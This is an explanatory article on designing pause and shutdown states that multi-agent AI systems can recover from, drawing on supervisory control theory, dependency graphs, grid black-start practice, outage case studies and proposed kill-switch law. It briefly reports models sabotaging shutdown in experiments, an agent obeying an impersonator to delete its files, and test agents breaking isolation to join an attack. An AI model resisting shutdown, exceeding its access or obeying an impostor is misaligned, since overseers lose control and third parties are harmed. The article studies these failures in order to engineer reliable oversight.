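# Designing shutdown and pause states that systems of AI agents can recover from

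## Ways of stopping a system of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, over many steps. If an agent with access to a bank account, a database or a company's servers gets a fact wrong, it acts on the error, whereas a chatbot would only misinform its reader. Many companies now run agents in groups, where some do the work and others check it or repair what breaks. The people responsible for such a group need ways to stop it when something goes wrong, and will usually want to restart it afterwards.

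Restarting a system of AI agents can be harder than stopping it. A restart may need a valid login, a network connection, another agent or a person with the right permissions, and the stop may have made these unavailable. The system then stays down after the danger has passed. Engineers faced versions of this problem long before AI agents existed, and two bodies of theory address it. Supervisory control theory, which came from industrial automation, provides a way to check whether a system can still reach a good state from whatever state it is in. Deadlock analysis, from the study of operating systems, traces which parts of a system are waiting for which others. Both analyses require an exact account of what a stop switches off, which the term "kill switch" does not provide.

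### A small deployment

An online shop might run five agents. Three are workers. The release agent deploys new versions of the shop's software, the refund agent reads complaints and refunds customers, and the stock agent updates the product database to match the warehouse. The fourth agent, a monitor, reads the log of everything the workers do and can order a halt. The fifth, a repair agent, restarts crashed processes and reverses faulty changes. All five get their credentials, the keys to the shop's accounts and databases, from one shared store, and each key expires after an hour. A human operator can pause or restart any agent from a web page, and logs in to it through the same store. The agents' programs run on servers rented from a cloud company, while the AI model behind them runs on its developer's servers.

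The model never touches the bank or the database directly. It produces a request, such as a $40 refund, and the ordinary software around it, called the harness, executes or refuses the request. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, places the point of control at this step, because once someone has revoked the credential or cut the connection, the action fails whatever the model produces.

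Telling the model to stop is a weaker measure. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some 2025 models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Those set-ups were artificial. In a benchmark of harmless everyday scenarios, models resisted shutdown at a rate of roughly 16%. Agents also sometimes stop when they shouldn't. One deployed agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights at the request of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop policy sets when to pause, throttle or shut down agents and on what terms they resume. Both kinds of failure are reasons to build this policy into the harness and the layers beneath it.

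### What each kind of stop switches off

Five kinds of stop recur in practice. The term "quarantine" comes from computer security, and "draining" comes from server maintenance. Companies use the terms differently, so the table gives working definitions.

| Kind of stop | What it switches off | What it leaves on |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Part of the agent's speed, or some of its permissions | The agent itself, which goes on working within tighter limits |
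| Draining | The intake of new tasks | Tasks already accepted, with the tools and credentials they need, until they finish |
| Quarantine | The agent's connections to other agents, tools and data | The process and its memory, open to inspection |
| Pause | Every further step by the agent | Its saved working state, from which it can continue at the same point |
| Shutdown | The process, and whatever existed only in its memory | Records stored elsewhere; continuing needs a fresh start |

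A halt here means a pause or shutdown imposed from outside the agent. Neither affects an in-flight action, which is one that began before the halt and whose outcome nobody yet knows. If the refund agent has already sent its request to the bank, the bank will process it whether or not the agent is still running.

Suppose the monitor notices that the refund agent has paid the same customer twice. A throttle of one refund a minute limits the loss while the operator investigates. Draining would be a poor choice, because the agent would work through the rest of its queue with the same fault. Quarantine preserves the evidence but leaves any agent waiting for its answer stuck. A shutdown is quick but may destroy the only record of which refunds have gone out, and a new copy of the agent could then pay them all again.

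Machinery engineers drew similar distinctions for motors and presses. The standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 is a controlled stop that removes power only after the machine has come to rest. Category 2 is a controlled stop that leaves the power on. For an agent, killing the process corresponds to category 0, draining followed by shutdown to category 1, and a pause to category 2.

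The gentler categories exist because an abrupt stop can do harm. Perez gives the example of an escalator, where an ordinary "glide stop" brings the steps to rest gradually, within 60 inches in the Washington metro, while the emergency button acts at once and can throw riders off their feet. In a chemical plant, cutting the power without regard to heat and pressure may cause the very release that the operators wanted to prevent, so the law there expects trained staff to follow a set sequence. Stopping agents abruptly carries a similar risk, because scheduled tasks and instructions already sent can still take effect. Unlike a motor, which can hold its position while at rest under power, a paused agent does not stay as it was, because its keys expire and the data it has read goes out of date.

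### Six places to halt an agent

Stops differ in where they are applied as well as in kind. Perez gives a non-exhaustive list of six sites.

| Site | What a halt there stops | What can carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions already issued | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The agent's use of that tool | The program may retry, substitute another tool or take another route | The company deploying the agent |
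| The server running the agent's program | That copy of the program | A new copy can start elsewhere | The deploying company or its cloud operator |
| The servers running the model | Answers to requests | The program, with its tool calls already sent | Model provider |
| The processors | Access to computing hardware | Chips already in use, since export controls govern purchase and not operation | Chip maker or regulator |
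| The power supply | The local equipment | Effects elsewhere; the cut may also corrupt the logs | Utility or data centre |

Halting a system at only one site is seldom enough. In the shop's refund system, if the model provider stops answering, the harness keeps running and still holds an unsent refund request. If the shop blocks the payment tool, the agent may look for another way to compensate the customer, perhaps by issuing vouchers. If the operator shuts down the server, the repair agent may treat the stopped process as a crash and start a new one. No halt at any of the six sites recalls an email the agent has already sent, cancels a payment it has made or restores a record it has overwritten. Control is also divided between the shop, which cannot switch off the provider's servers, and the provider, which cannot see the shop's queue of pending refunds.

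Specialists differ on how much this matters, though their views are compatible. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who thinks a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. He means stopping activity on machines whose location is known, and considers doing the same on a global scale almost impossible. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to speak of an "ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate and safely degrade a system, and thinks companies must settle in advance how they will respond. Stopping agents that have to resume work is harder than unplugging a cable, because doing that doesn't establish what state their unfinished tasks are in.

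Perez concludes from an incident in July 2026 that agents can also be halted at a place the list leaves out, the channel between them. During an internal test of hacking ability, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages through a shared repository of software components that they were meant only to read. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the attack and shut it down, although it could not tell who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. In the shop, halting agents this way would mean being able to cut the messages between the workers, the monitor and the repair agent, though they would also use those messages to coordinate a recovery.

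Perez had two language models code 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, the technical means were mostly missing for agentic systems, while for deepfakes and other harms from information, mostly no one had the legal authority to act. The 80% figure is not an estimate of how AI systems behave in general, because agentic systems made up only about a tenth of the sample and an incident database will under-record stops that worked.

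### A pause with stated terms

For most of these stops there is no agreed specification. The pause has a fairly exact one in Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, which proposes a policy engine that checks an agent's conduct at seven points, from the forming of a plan to the writing of the audit record. Tallam's pause takes three inputs:

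- the current execution state, σ;
- a condition for resuming, φ, which is a statement that is either true or false at any moment;
- an optional timeout, τ.

The engine suspends the agent, saves its state and issues a resumption token. The agent continues from the saved state when a specified condition is met or a time limit runs out. Later checks can use the evidence that the condition was met.

The optional timeout τ determines whether an agent eventually resumes if the condition φ is never met. Suppose the refund agent pauses before a $4,000 payment, and φ is "the bank has confirmed that no earlier refund went through". A thirty-minute timeout guarantees that the pause ends, but the agent then resumes even if the bank has not replied, and only a later check could stop the payment. Without a timeout, the agent does not pay until the bank confirms, but it waits forever if the confirmation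 never comes.

The engine builds its responses from six basic actions, called interruption primitives, and pause is one of them. Escalate passes the decision to a higher authority, often a person, and holds the agent until an answer arrives. Narrow, a form of throttle, lets the agent proceed with fewer permissions. Modify rewrites the proposed action before it takes effect. Defer also waits for a condition, but when its deadline passes, the engine evaluates the case again and may choose another primitive. Rollback returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and runs compensating actions, such as reversing a payment, for what the agent has done since.

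Which of these will work depends on timing. Until a tool call leaves the system, the moment Tallam calls action commit, the engine can block the action locally and nothing outside has changed. After that, only a rollback helps, and it works only if a compensating action exists. Tallam argues that the six primitives cover every intervention such a system needs, but the argument is structural and has no formal proof, and the published measurements are of the policy engine's core, not a complete system with live agents. None of the six primitives ends an agent's process, so a stop policy built on them would have to add shutdown from elsewhere.

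### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty to make AI systems stoppable. Under Article 14(4)(e), as Perez quotes it, the human overseer of a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". "High-risk" is a legal category for sensitive uses such as decisions about jobs or credit. The shop's refund agent would probably fall outside it. The provider must build the stopping capability, and the deployer must assign the overseers. Article 26(5) separately requires deployers to suspend use when they have reason to think the system presents a risk.

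The Act does not define a safe state. Engineers can define one for a chemical reactor by specifying temperatures and pressures, but for a group of agents it depends on which of the six sites someone halted and what they preserved at each. For example, an agent managing a shop's stock leaves the records wrong if it stops between two linked database changes. Article 14 also does not cover restarting.

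The United States has no AI-specific law that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill that would create one. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes it as requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The sponsor's posted text, dated 13 July, requires developers to be able to do four things: stop inference (running the model to produce output); terminate users' access; suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use; and shut the technology down. Throttling appears only in a list of graduated measures that the Secretary of Homeland Security must consider when writing the rules. That list also includes moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The Secretary must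 also weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

After a serious incident, the Secretary could order a company to act and penalize it up to $20 million a day if it refused. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and its telemetry, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The bill applies to systems whose computing cost exceeds $100 million and to companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would not cover an online shop but might cover the shop's model provider. If the provider were ordered to stop inference, the model behind the shop's agents would halt, but their harnesses would keep running, with requests already sent. The bill does not require anyone to save the agents' half-finished work, which is on the shop's side.

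The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917 (U.S. Congress). In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted it passed before the present Congress ends in January. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) lists two related bills from September, the AI Emergency Button Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act, the second of which would have the federal standards institute develop standards for controlling agents.

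The Kill Switch bill's only provisions for restarting are ways to contest an order. A company may ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and five days without a response counts as a refusal. A federal appeals court can also review the order if a petition is filed within 60 days. The order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no condition for lifting it. This omission is typical of the forty AI-governance instruments that Perez surveys. Seven contain a binding stop requirement, and none specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence.

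### States, events and transitions

To ask whether a stopped system can get back to work, one needs a description precise enough to search. The usual one has three ingredients. A state is a complete description of the system at a chosen level of detail. An event is something that happens at an instant, and a transition is a rule that a given event takes the system from one state to another. For a single agent that can only be running or paused, the whole description fits in a small drawing:

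```
              pause
  RUNNING ------------> PAUSED
     ^                     |
     |                     |
     +---------------------+
              resume
```

The transition function δ is defined by δ(running, pause) = paused and δ(paused, resume) = running. It is undefined for every other combination of state and input, so a running agent, for example, cannot resume.

The drawing leaves out the in-flight action, which the refund agent needs. If each state also records whether a refund request is with the bank, there are four states and two more events, "send" and "finish".

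| State | send | finish | pause | resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0: running, nothing in flight | R1 | – | P0 | – |
| R1: running, refund in flight | – | R0 | P1 | – |
| P0: paused, nothing in flight | – | – | – | R0 |
| P1: paused, refund in flight | – | P0 | – | R1 |

If an agent sends a payment and is paused before the bank finishes the transfer, the money leaves the account while the agent is paused. The agent goes from R0 (running, no transfer pending) to R1 (running, one pending), then to P1 (paused, one pending) and P0 (paused, none pending). The harness can refuse a "send", but the bank controls "finish", so the pause doesn't stop it.

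The number of states in such a description grows fast. If each of the shop's five agents has four states and all combinations are possible, the group has 4⁵ = 1,024 combined states. Adding whether the operator's login works doubles the number to 2,048. The drawing leaves this out, showing an arrow from paused back to running but not the conditions for resuming. If resuming requires the operator to log in, and the halt revoked every key in the shared store with no other way of issuing new ones, then the paused state is absorbing, meaning that no sequence of events leads out of it.

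## Halts that disable their own recovery

### Absorbing states

Once a halt has revoked every key, "resume" no longer works, so the refund agent's state P0 (paused, nothing in flight) has no exit and is absorbing. P1 (paused, refund in flight) is not, because the bank will still move the agent from there to P0. The agent is just as stuck in either state, and the idea that covers both is an absorbing set. This is a group of states, A, that no event leads out of:

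δ(s, e) ∈ A for every state s in A and every event e that can occur in s.

Here A is {P0, P1}. The set of all the system's states also trivially satisfies the definition, so a designer has to check whether an absorbing set contains a marked state. A marked state is one the designer counts as success, because either normal operation has resumed or the system has reached an intended and orderly end. A stop policy should keep the system out of any absorbing set that has no marked state.

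To an operator looking at a dashboard, several quite different situations can resemble such a halt.

| Situation | Can the system reach a marked state? | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbing halt | No | The halt revoked every key, and nobody can issue new ones |
| Intended end | It is already in one | The shop retires the stock agent after its last update and deletes its key |
| Long delay | Yes, but slowly | The only person who can issue new keys is on a nine-hour flight |
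| Livelock | No, although events keep occurring | The repair agent restarts the refund agent, the monitor finds the old double payment in the log and halts it again, and so on for ever |

The agent in the livelock leaves each state within seconds, so no single state is absorbing, but the states together form an absorbing set. An alarm for frozen processes would miss this. Conversely, a long delay can be mistaken for an absorbing halt. Eight hours into the flight, the shop looks exactly as it would after such a halt, and only someone who knows about the traveller can tell the difference.

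### The argument, premise by premise

Anything a restart needs, from a login to electric power, is a recovery capability. The argument that a safety halt can trap the system it was meant to protect has three premises:

1. The halt switches off a set of capabilities.
2. Every route to recovery needs at least one capability in that set.
3. Nobody outside the system can supply what is missing.

If all three hold, the system cannot leave the halt. Strictly, the third premise has to hold for every route, and a little notation makes this exact. Let H be the capabilities that the halt removes and S the capabilities that outsiders can supply. Each route Rᵢ is the set of capabilities that the route needs. A route is open if

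Rᵢ ∩ H ⊆ S,

which means that outsiders can supply everything on the route that the halt took away. The system is trapped if no route is open.

The shop has two ways to restart its agents. The operator can log in to the web page and restart them, or the repair agent can restart them with its key. A halt that pauses all five agents and revokes all keys blocks both, because it disables the operator's login as well as the repair agent and its key. If a colleague can issue the operator a new login without using the store, the operator can restart the agents even while the repair agent is paused.

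The first premise is hardly in doubt, because every halt switches something off, though quarantining only the refund agent removes far less than halting everything. Whether the second premise holds depends on the design. It can hold by accident, because companies tend to run many things through one login system or network. People are most inclined to reject the third premise.

### The Facebook outage of October 2021

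On 4 October 2021, Facebook lost its connection to the internet and most of its means of restoring it. According to Facebook (2021), the outage began during routine maintenance on the backbone, the company's own fibre network between its data centres. A command meant to assess the backbone's spare capacity disconnected all of it. An audit tool should have blocked the command but failed to because of a bug.

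An automatic safety check then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run its DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. These servers advertise the routes that the rest of the internet uses to reach them, and withdraw those routes if they lose contact with the data centres. This is sensible when one site has a broken link, because traffic can go to a healthy site instead. But with the whole backbone down, all the sites failed the check at once and withdrew their routes, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running.

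Engineers could not reach the data centres over the network, and many of their internal investigation tools needed DNS. The out-of-band network, a separate connection kept for emergencies, was also down, so Facebook had to send people to the data centres. Security measures slowed the work further by making the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even with physical access. According to news reports cited in Communications of the ACM, engineers could not get into the buildings at all, though this can only have been true for part of the day.

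The original fault and the automatic safety check each removed some of the means of recovery. If the sites had kept advertising their routes, some of the tools might have worked, but the backbone would still have been down, leaving the engineers with no network path to the data centres.

Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, could time the outage from outside Facebook. *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* (Martinho and Strickx) reports that facebook.com became unavailable at about 15:50 UTC and returned at about 21:20, roughly five and a half hours later.

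### Absorbing relative to what?

Facebook recovered, so the outage was not absorbing in the strict sense. It was absorbing only in a model limited to what Facebook's staff could do remotely, where no sequence of events restores the backbone. Once the model also includes engineers who can travel to a data centre and work on the routers, the same state has an exit.

Whether a state is absorbing also depends on a time limit. A state is absorbing within time T if no sequence of events that could finish within T leads to a marked state. Judging by how long the repair took, Facebook's outage was absorbing within one hour but not within six. A company whose customers can wait a day would call it a long delay, but a hospital that lost its patient records for five and a half hours might not care whether the state was absorbing or only slow to leave.

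Sometimes the system itself sets T. The shop's keys expire after an hour. If an agent can renew a key only by presenting one that is still valid, it can resume after a pause of 50 minutes but not after one of 70. An operator who pauses the agent over a long lunch may therefore be unable to resume it, even if nobody changes anything in the meantime. A stop policy needs to record whether each recovery capability survives the moment of the halt and how long it lasts.

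### Can people always step in?

People can often step in after a halt, which is a natural objection to the third premise. They can drive to a data centre, tow a car or telephone a bank, and the Facebook engineers ended the outage by going to the machines. But if a halt wipes the only copy of an encryption key, no engineer can recover the data that the key protected. More commonly, people could help in principle, but they need a clear road, a phone signal, a door pass or enough colleagues, and the halt or its consequences may have made those unavailable too.

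On 4 July 2026, dozens of driverless Waymo cars got stuck in traffic around San Francisco's fireworks, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo had an employee in the city's Emergency Operations Center and a team that could take manual control of stuck cars, as The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported. Several cars ran out of battery anyway, and tow trucks could not get to them through the traffic. The city's emergency management department wrote that clearing them took two hours, while Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, put the time at several hours. Waymo has confirmed that some cars ran out of power but not how many, according to Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*.

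A traffic jam stopped these cars, not a stop policy, so the incident is evidence only about the rescue. While they waited, the cars used up battery charge that they needed to recover. The rescuers also depended on the roads that the cars were blocking. San Francisco's mayor wrote that immobilised autonomous vehicles ultimately brought traffic to a standstill, in a letter quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). But the president of the city's Board of Supervisors told the San Francisco Chronicle that stalled Waymos were only one part of a bad night, as Barmann notes.

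The mayor's letter cited reports that the manual overrides intended for public safety staff "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicles, told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications cannot get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants cannot free 100 cars at the same time. Many people nearby lost phone service that evening, but it is not clear whether the Waymos did. Cars, at least, can be moved by hand, as people did with more than 60 Waymos during the power cut of December 2025 (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

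In a larger failure on the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors still opened, but some passengers did not want to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some spent nearly two hours inside.

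Passengers gave conflicting accounts of the help available. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that one passenger pressed the emergency button, reached customer service within about fifteen seconds, was told that the network had failed, and got out of the car. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that another passenger said the system kept cutting off his emergency calls and the hotline answered only after more than 20 attempts.

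The cause is still not public. The police spoke of a suspected system failure, and FintecDaily reports that by early September Baidu had not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed. A July commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stop, without naming a source, to a loss of contact between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule to stop in place. If so, the same lost connection stopped the cars and cut them off from remote help, much as the loss of Facebook's backbone did. Otherwise, the incident is weak evidence about halts that disable their own recovery, though it still shows that a fleet can stop faster than people can attend to it.

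The commentary also describes a draft national standard, completed in June, that would require a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. Such a rule addresses the second premise by adding a way to recover that does not need the network.

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April, and riders could not hail cars again until early August, when service resumed in three outlying districts. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the Chinese authorities had meanwhile suspended new permits for autonomous driving across the country. Authorisation was back in force by 23 July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). The four months without service were a long delay rather than an absorbing halt, because Baidu and the regulators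 could decide to end them. The passengers' two hours are the better comparison with Facebook.

In most physical systems, someone can eventually end the halt, so the objection holds against the claim that nobody ever can. It is much weaker against the claim that nobody can end the halt in time, which is usually what matters to a stranded passenger or someone owed a refund. A post at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society calls for robotaxi emergency plans that allow for lost communications and for overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews.

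### Drawing the dependency graph

Engineers can look for these halts in advance by drawing a graph of what recovery depends on. They write down each recovery step, draw an arrow from it to everything it needs, and repeat this for each of those things until they reach items that need nothing further. Then they mark whatever the halt removes. For Facebook the result would look roughly like this:

```
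restore the backbone
 |
 +-- remotely, which needs
 |     +-- a network path: the backbone (down)
 |     |                   or the out-of-band network (down)
 |     +-- internal tools --> DNS --> advertised routes
 |                                        --> the backbone (down)
 |
 +-- on site, which needs
       +-- engineers in the building --> security clearance (slow)
       +-- routers they can modify by hand (slow)
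```

The remote branch is circular, since restoring the backbone requires the backbone. Circular dependencies are easy to miss in a large diagram because each arrow looks reasonable by itself. A more reliable method is to list what can be made available after the halt, starting with everything that survives it and needs nothing else. Designers then add any item whose requirements are all on the list, and repeat until a round adds nothing. If an item can be restored in several ways, one complete set of requirements is enough. Anything missing from the final list cannot be restored.

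Suppose the shop's monitor pauses all five agents and revokes every key in the shared store. The shop also has an administrator account with its cloud company, and the operator keeps the separate password for that account in a drawer.

| Round | What becomes available | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operator; the cloud password | The halt affects neither |
| 1 | Control of the servers | The cloud password |
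| 2 | New keys in the store | Control of the servers |
| 3 | The operator's login to the web page | A new key |
| 4 | The five agents | The web page, and new keys for each agent |

Suppose a colleague moves the cloud password into the shared store. Round 0 then leaves only the operator, and round 1 adds nothing, because logging in to the web page requires a key, issuing a key requires control of the servers, and controlling the servers requires the password behind that login. The halt has become absorbing even though nobody has changed the agents, the monitor or the stop policy. Teams should redraw the graph whenever they move a credential or a service, not only when they revise the halting rules.

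The graph records each capability only as present or absent. It does not show that a key will expire in ten minutes, or that the bank may complete a refund halfway through the restart. The formal nonblocking test in the next section deals with the order of events. Neither method can find a dependency that nobody wrote down, and someone drawing the graph from memory could easily miss, for example, that an emergency network fails along with the main one.

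### Black start

Electricity grid operators have long had to plan for this problem. A large power station needs electricity to run its pumps, fans and controls before it can generate any, and it normally draws that electricity from the grid. After a complete blackout, the grid cannot supply it. Operators then use a standard procedure called black start, restarting the grid from generating units that can start without outside power. Hydroelectric stations are well suited to this because a battery or small diesel generator can supply enough power to open their water gates. Some gas turbines can also start from their own diesel engines.

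Grid operators prepare a restoration plan that names the units, the lines and the order in which to use them. The first unit sends power along a chosen line to a larger station, which uses it to start. Operators then reconnect customers in small blocks, so that demand does not exceed supply, and connect the separate live areas once their frequencies match. Neighbouring grids can also help. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, the Spanish operator used its own hydroelectric stations and the lines from France and Morocco.

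Black-start units rarely have to restart a grid, so a fault in one could go unnoticed for years. The North American reliability standard EOP-005 requires a test of each unit at least once every three years, including whether it can start without support from the grid. Operators must also verify the restoration plan through testing, simulation or actual events, and train their staff in it.

The shop's equivalent of a black-start unit is the operator with the cloud password in a drawer and a set of instructions on paper. A restoration plan might bring back the key store first, then the monitor, then the repair agent, and then the workers one at a time. The monitor comes before the workers so that they never run unobserved. To practice the plan, the shop could revoke every key in a test copy of the system and measure how long the operator takes to get it running again.

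Before its October 2021 outage, Facebook already held drills of this kind, called "storms", in which staff take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. During the outage, power use at individual data centres dropped by tens of megawatts, and restoring all the traffic at once could have damaged equipment or caused new crashes. Staff who had practised in storms brought the load back gradually. But Facebook had never simulated the loss of its entire backbone, so the drills helped more with this last stage of the recovery than with the hours it took to reach the routers.

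A way in that survives every halt is a security risk, because an attacker could use it, and so could an agent that the monitor had good reason to stop. Facebook wrote in its account that better security every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. Keeping the password on paper is a compromise, since no agent can read it there and it delays the operator by only a few minutes.

### How rare is rare enough?

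Even if a system fails to recover from only a small share of its halts, the risk of getting stuck accumulates over many halts. Suppose that it cannot recover from 2% of them, a figure chosen only for illustration. The probability that it recovers from 50 halts in a row is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the chance of at least one halt that it cannot recover from is about 64%. An operator that halts its agents once a week would reach 50 halts in under a year.

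The calculation assumes that halts are independent, which is false when the cause is a design flaw. If one shop in 50 keeps its only cloud password in the store, that shop gets stuck the first time it revokes all its keys, while the other 49 never get stuck for this reason. The risk for a shop picked at random is 2%, whether it halts its agents once or 50 times.

Drills alone are a slow way to rule out rare failures. After 50 successful drills in a row, under the same assumption of independence, a team can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 6%. Getting that bound below 2% takes 149 successes in a row. Searching all the states of a model can find a bad halt that no drill has tried, provided that the model includes whatever causes it.

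## What nonblocking means and how to compute it

### Plant, supervisor and marked states

Supervisory control theory covers the order of events and events that nobody in the shop can prevent, both of which a dependency graph leaves out. The control engineers Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded it in the 1980s with factories and communication networks in mind. The textbook by Cassandras and Lafortune is a standard introduction.

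Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, their survey of 1989, separate the plant from the supervisor. The plant is the thing that needs controlling, described by everything it could do if nobody intervened. In the shop it includes the agents, the bank, the key store and the human operator. The supervisor is the part of the harness that applies the stop policy. In notation, the plant is

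G = (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, Qₘ),

where Q is the set of states, Σ the set of events, δ the transition function, q₀ the initial state and Qₘ the set of marked states.

Every event is either controllable or uncontrollable. The supervisor can refuse a controllable event, such as the refund agent's "send", but not an uncontrollable one, such as the bank's "finish". Ramadge and Wonham's examples of uncontrollable events are a machine breaking down and a network losing a packet. After each event, the supervisor decides which controllable events to allow next. If it allows several, the theory makes no assumption about which will occur.

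One of the survey's examples is a factory machine that is idle, working or down. The idle state is marked, because a machine that returns to it has completed a cycle of work and can begin another.

A supervised system is nonblocking if, from every state it can reach, some sequence of events that the supervisor allows leads to a marked state. In a finite system, this is equivalent to every reachable absorbing set containing a marked state. If a reachable state cannot lead to a marked one, that state and all the states that can follow it form an absorbing set with no marked state. The test therefore detects livelock as well as deadlock.

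Computer scientists write the same condition in temporal logic, a notation for statements about possible futures:

AG EF marked

AG means "at every moment of every possible run", and EF means "some continuation eventually reaches". The formula is about what could happen next, so checking it requires searching a model of the system; a log of past events isn't enough.

### When a nonblocking supervisor exists

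Suppose a designer wants to confine the system to a set of states C. A supervisor can do this without blocking if C meets three conditions:

- C contains the initial state and no unsafe state.
- No uncontrollable event leads out of C. That is, δ(q, u) is in C for every state q in C and every uncontrollable event u that can occur in q.
- From every state in C, some path that stays inside C leads to a marked state.

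The supervisor then disables exactly the controllable events that would lead out of C. It needs only the current state, not the history.

The second condition is controllability. Ramadge and Wonham state it for sequences of events instead of states. Let L be all the sequences the plant can produce, K the complete sequences the designer wants, and K̄ the same sequences together with all their beginnings. K is controllable if

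K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄,

where Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events. In words, if a wanted sequence is under way and an uncontrollable event can occur next, the result must still be the beginning of a wanted sequence. The rule "the refund agent never develops a fault" fails this test, because a fault can follow any healthy run and no supervisor can refuse it.

Ramadge and Wonham proved that controllability is almost sufficient for any nonempty K whose sequences all end in marked states. A nonblocking supervisor that produces exactly K exists if and only if K is controllable and K̄ ∩ Lₘ = K, where Lₘ is the set of all the plant's sequences that end in a marked state. The equation is needed because a supervisor cannot unmark a state. If a sequence in K passes through a marked state, the part of it that ends there must also be in K.

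When the wanted behaviour fails the test, the designer can look for a part of it that passes. If two sets of states both meet the three conditions, so does their union, so there is a single largest set. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, the founding paper by Ramadge and Wonham (1987), had already reduced the existence of a supervisor to finding the largest controllable part of the legal behaviour. The supervisor built on the largest set is the least restrictive one that is both safe and nonblocking. Being least restrictive matters for a stop policy because a supervisor can easily be safe by refusing everything.

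### Removing states until nothing changes

A short algorithm finds the largest set. It starts with all the states except the unsafe ones and repeats two steps:

1. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads out of the remaining set.
2. Remove every state that cannot reach a marked state by a path inside the remaining set.

The computation stops when a full round removes nothing. The remaining set of states is called a fixed point because applying the two steps again does not change it. If the initial state has been removed, no safe nonblocking supervisor exists.

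The steps have to alternate because removing states in one can make more removals necessary in the other. Removing a state because an uncontrollable event leads from it out of the remaining set may cut another state's only path to a marked state. That state must then be removed too, and a third state may have an uncontrollable event leading to it. The algorithm never removes a state wrongly, since each removed state either has an event leading out of the remaining set that no supervisor can prevent or has no remaining path to a marked state.

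Every round except the last removes at least one state, so a model with n states needs at most n + 1 rounds. In Ramadge and Wonham's version, one machine with m states describes the plant and another with n states describes the wanted behaviour, and the procedure settles within mn rounds. But m can be very large, since twenty agents with four states each have about a trillion combined states. Designers avoid this problem by using more compact notations such as Petri nets, or by building several small supervisors, although Ramadge and Wonham warn that two nonblocking supervisors can block each other.

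One of their examples puts a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms with one-way doors. The supervisor can shut every door except one that the cat uses. The animals must never meet, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. There are 25 combined positions, but the computed supervisor has only two states. While both animals are at home, either may leave. Once one has left, the supervisor keeps the other shut in.

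### Five versions of one halt

A model of the shop's refund agent is small enough to work through by hand. The agent starts in R0 (running and healthy), the only marked state. An uncontrollable fault makes it lose track of which refunds it has paid and moves it to R1 (running and faulty). If it keeps working in R1, it pays somebody twice and enters the unsafe state X. The monitor can halt it, which moves it to H1 (halted and faulty). From H0 (halted and healthy), it can resume.

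```
          fault            work
   R0 -----------> R1 -----------> X
   ^               |
   | resume        | halt
   |               v
   H0              H1
```

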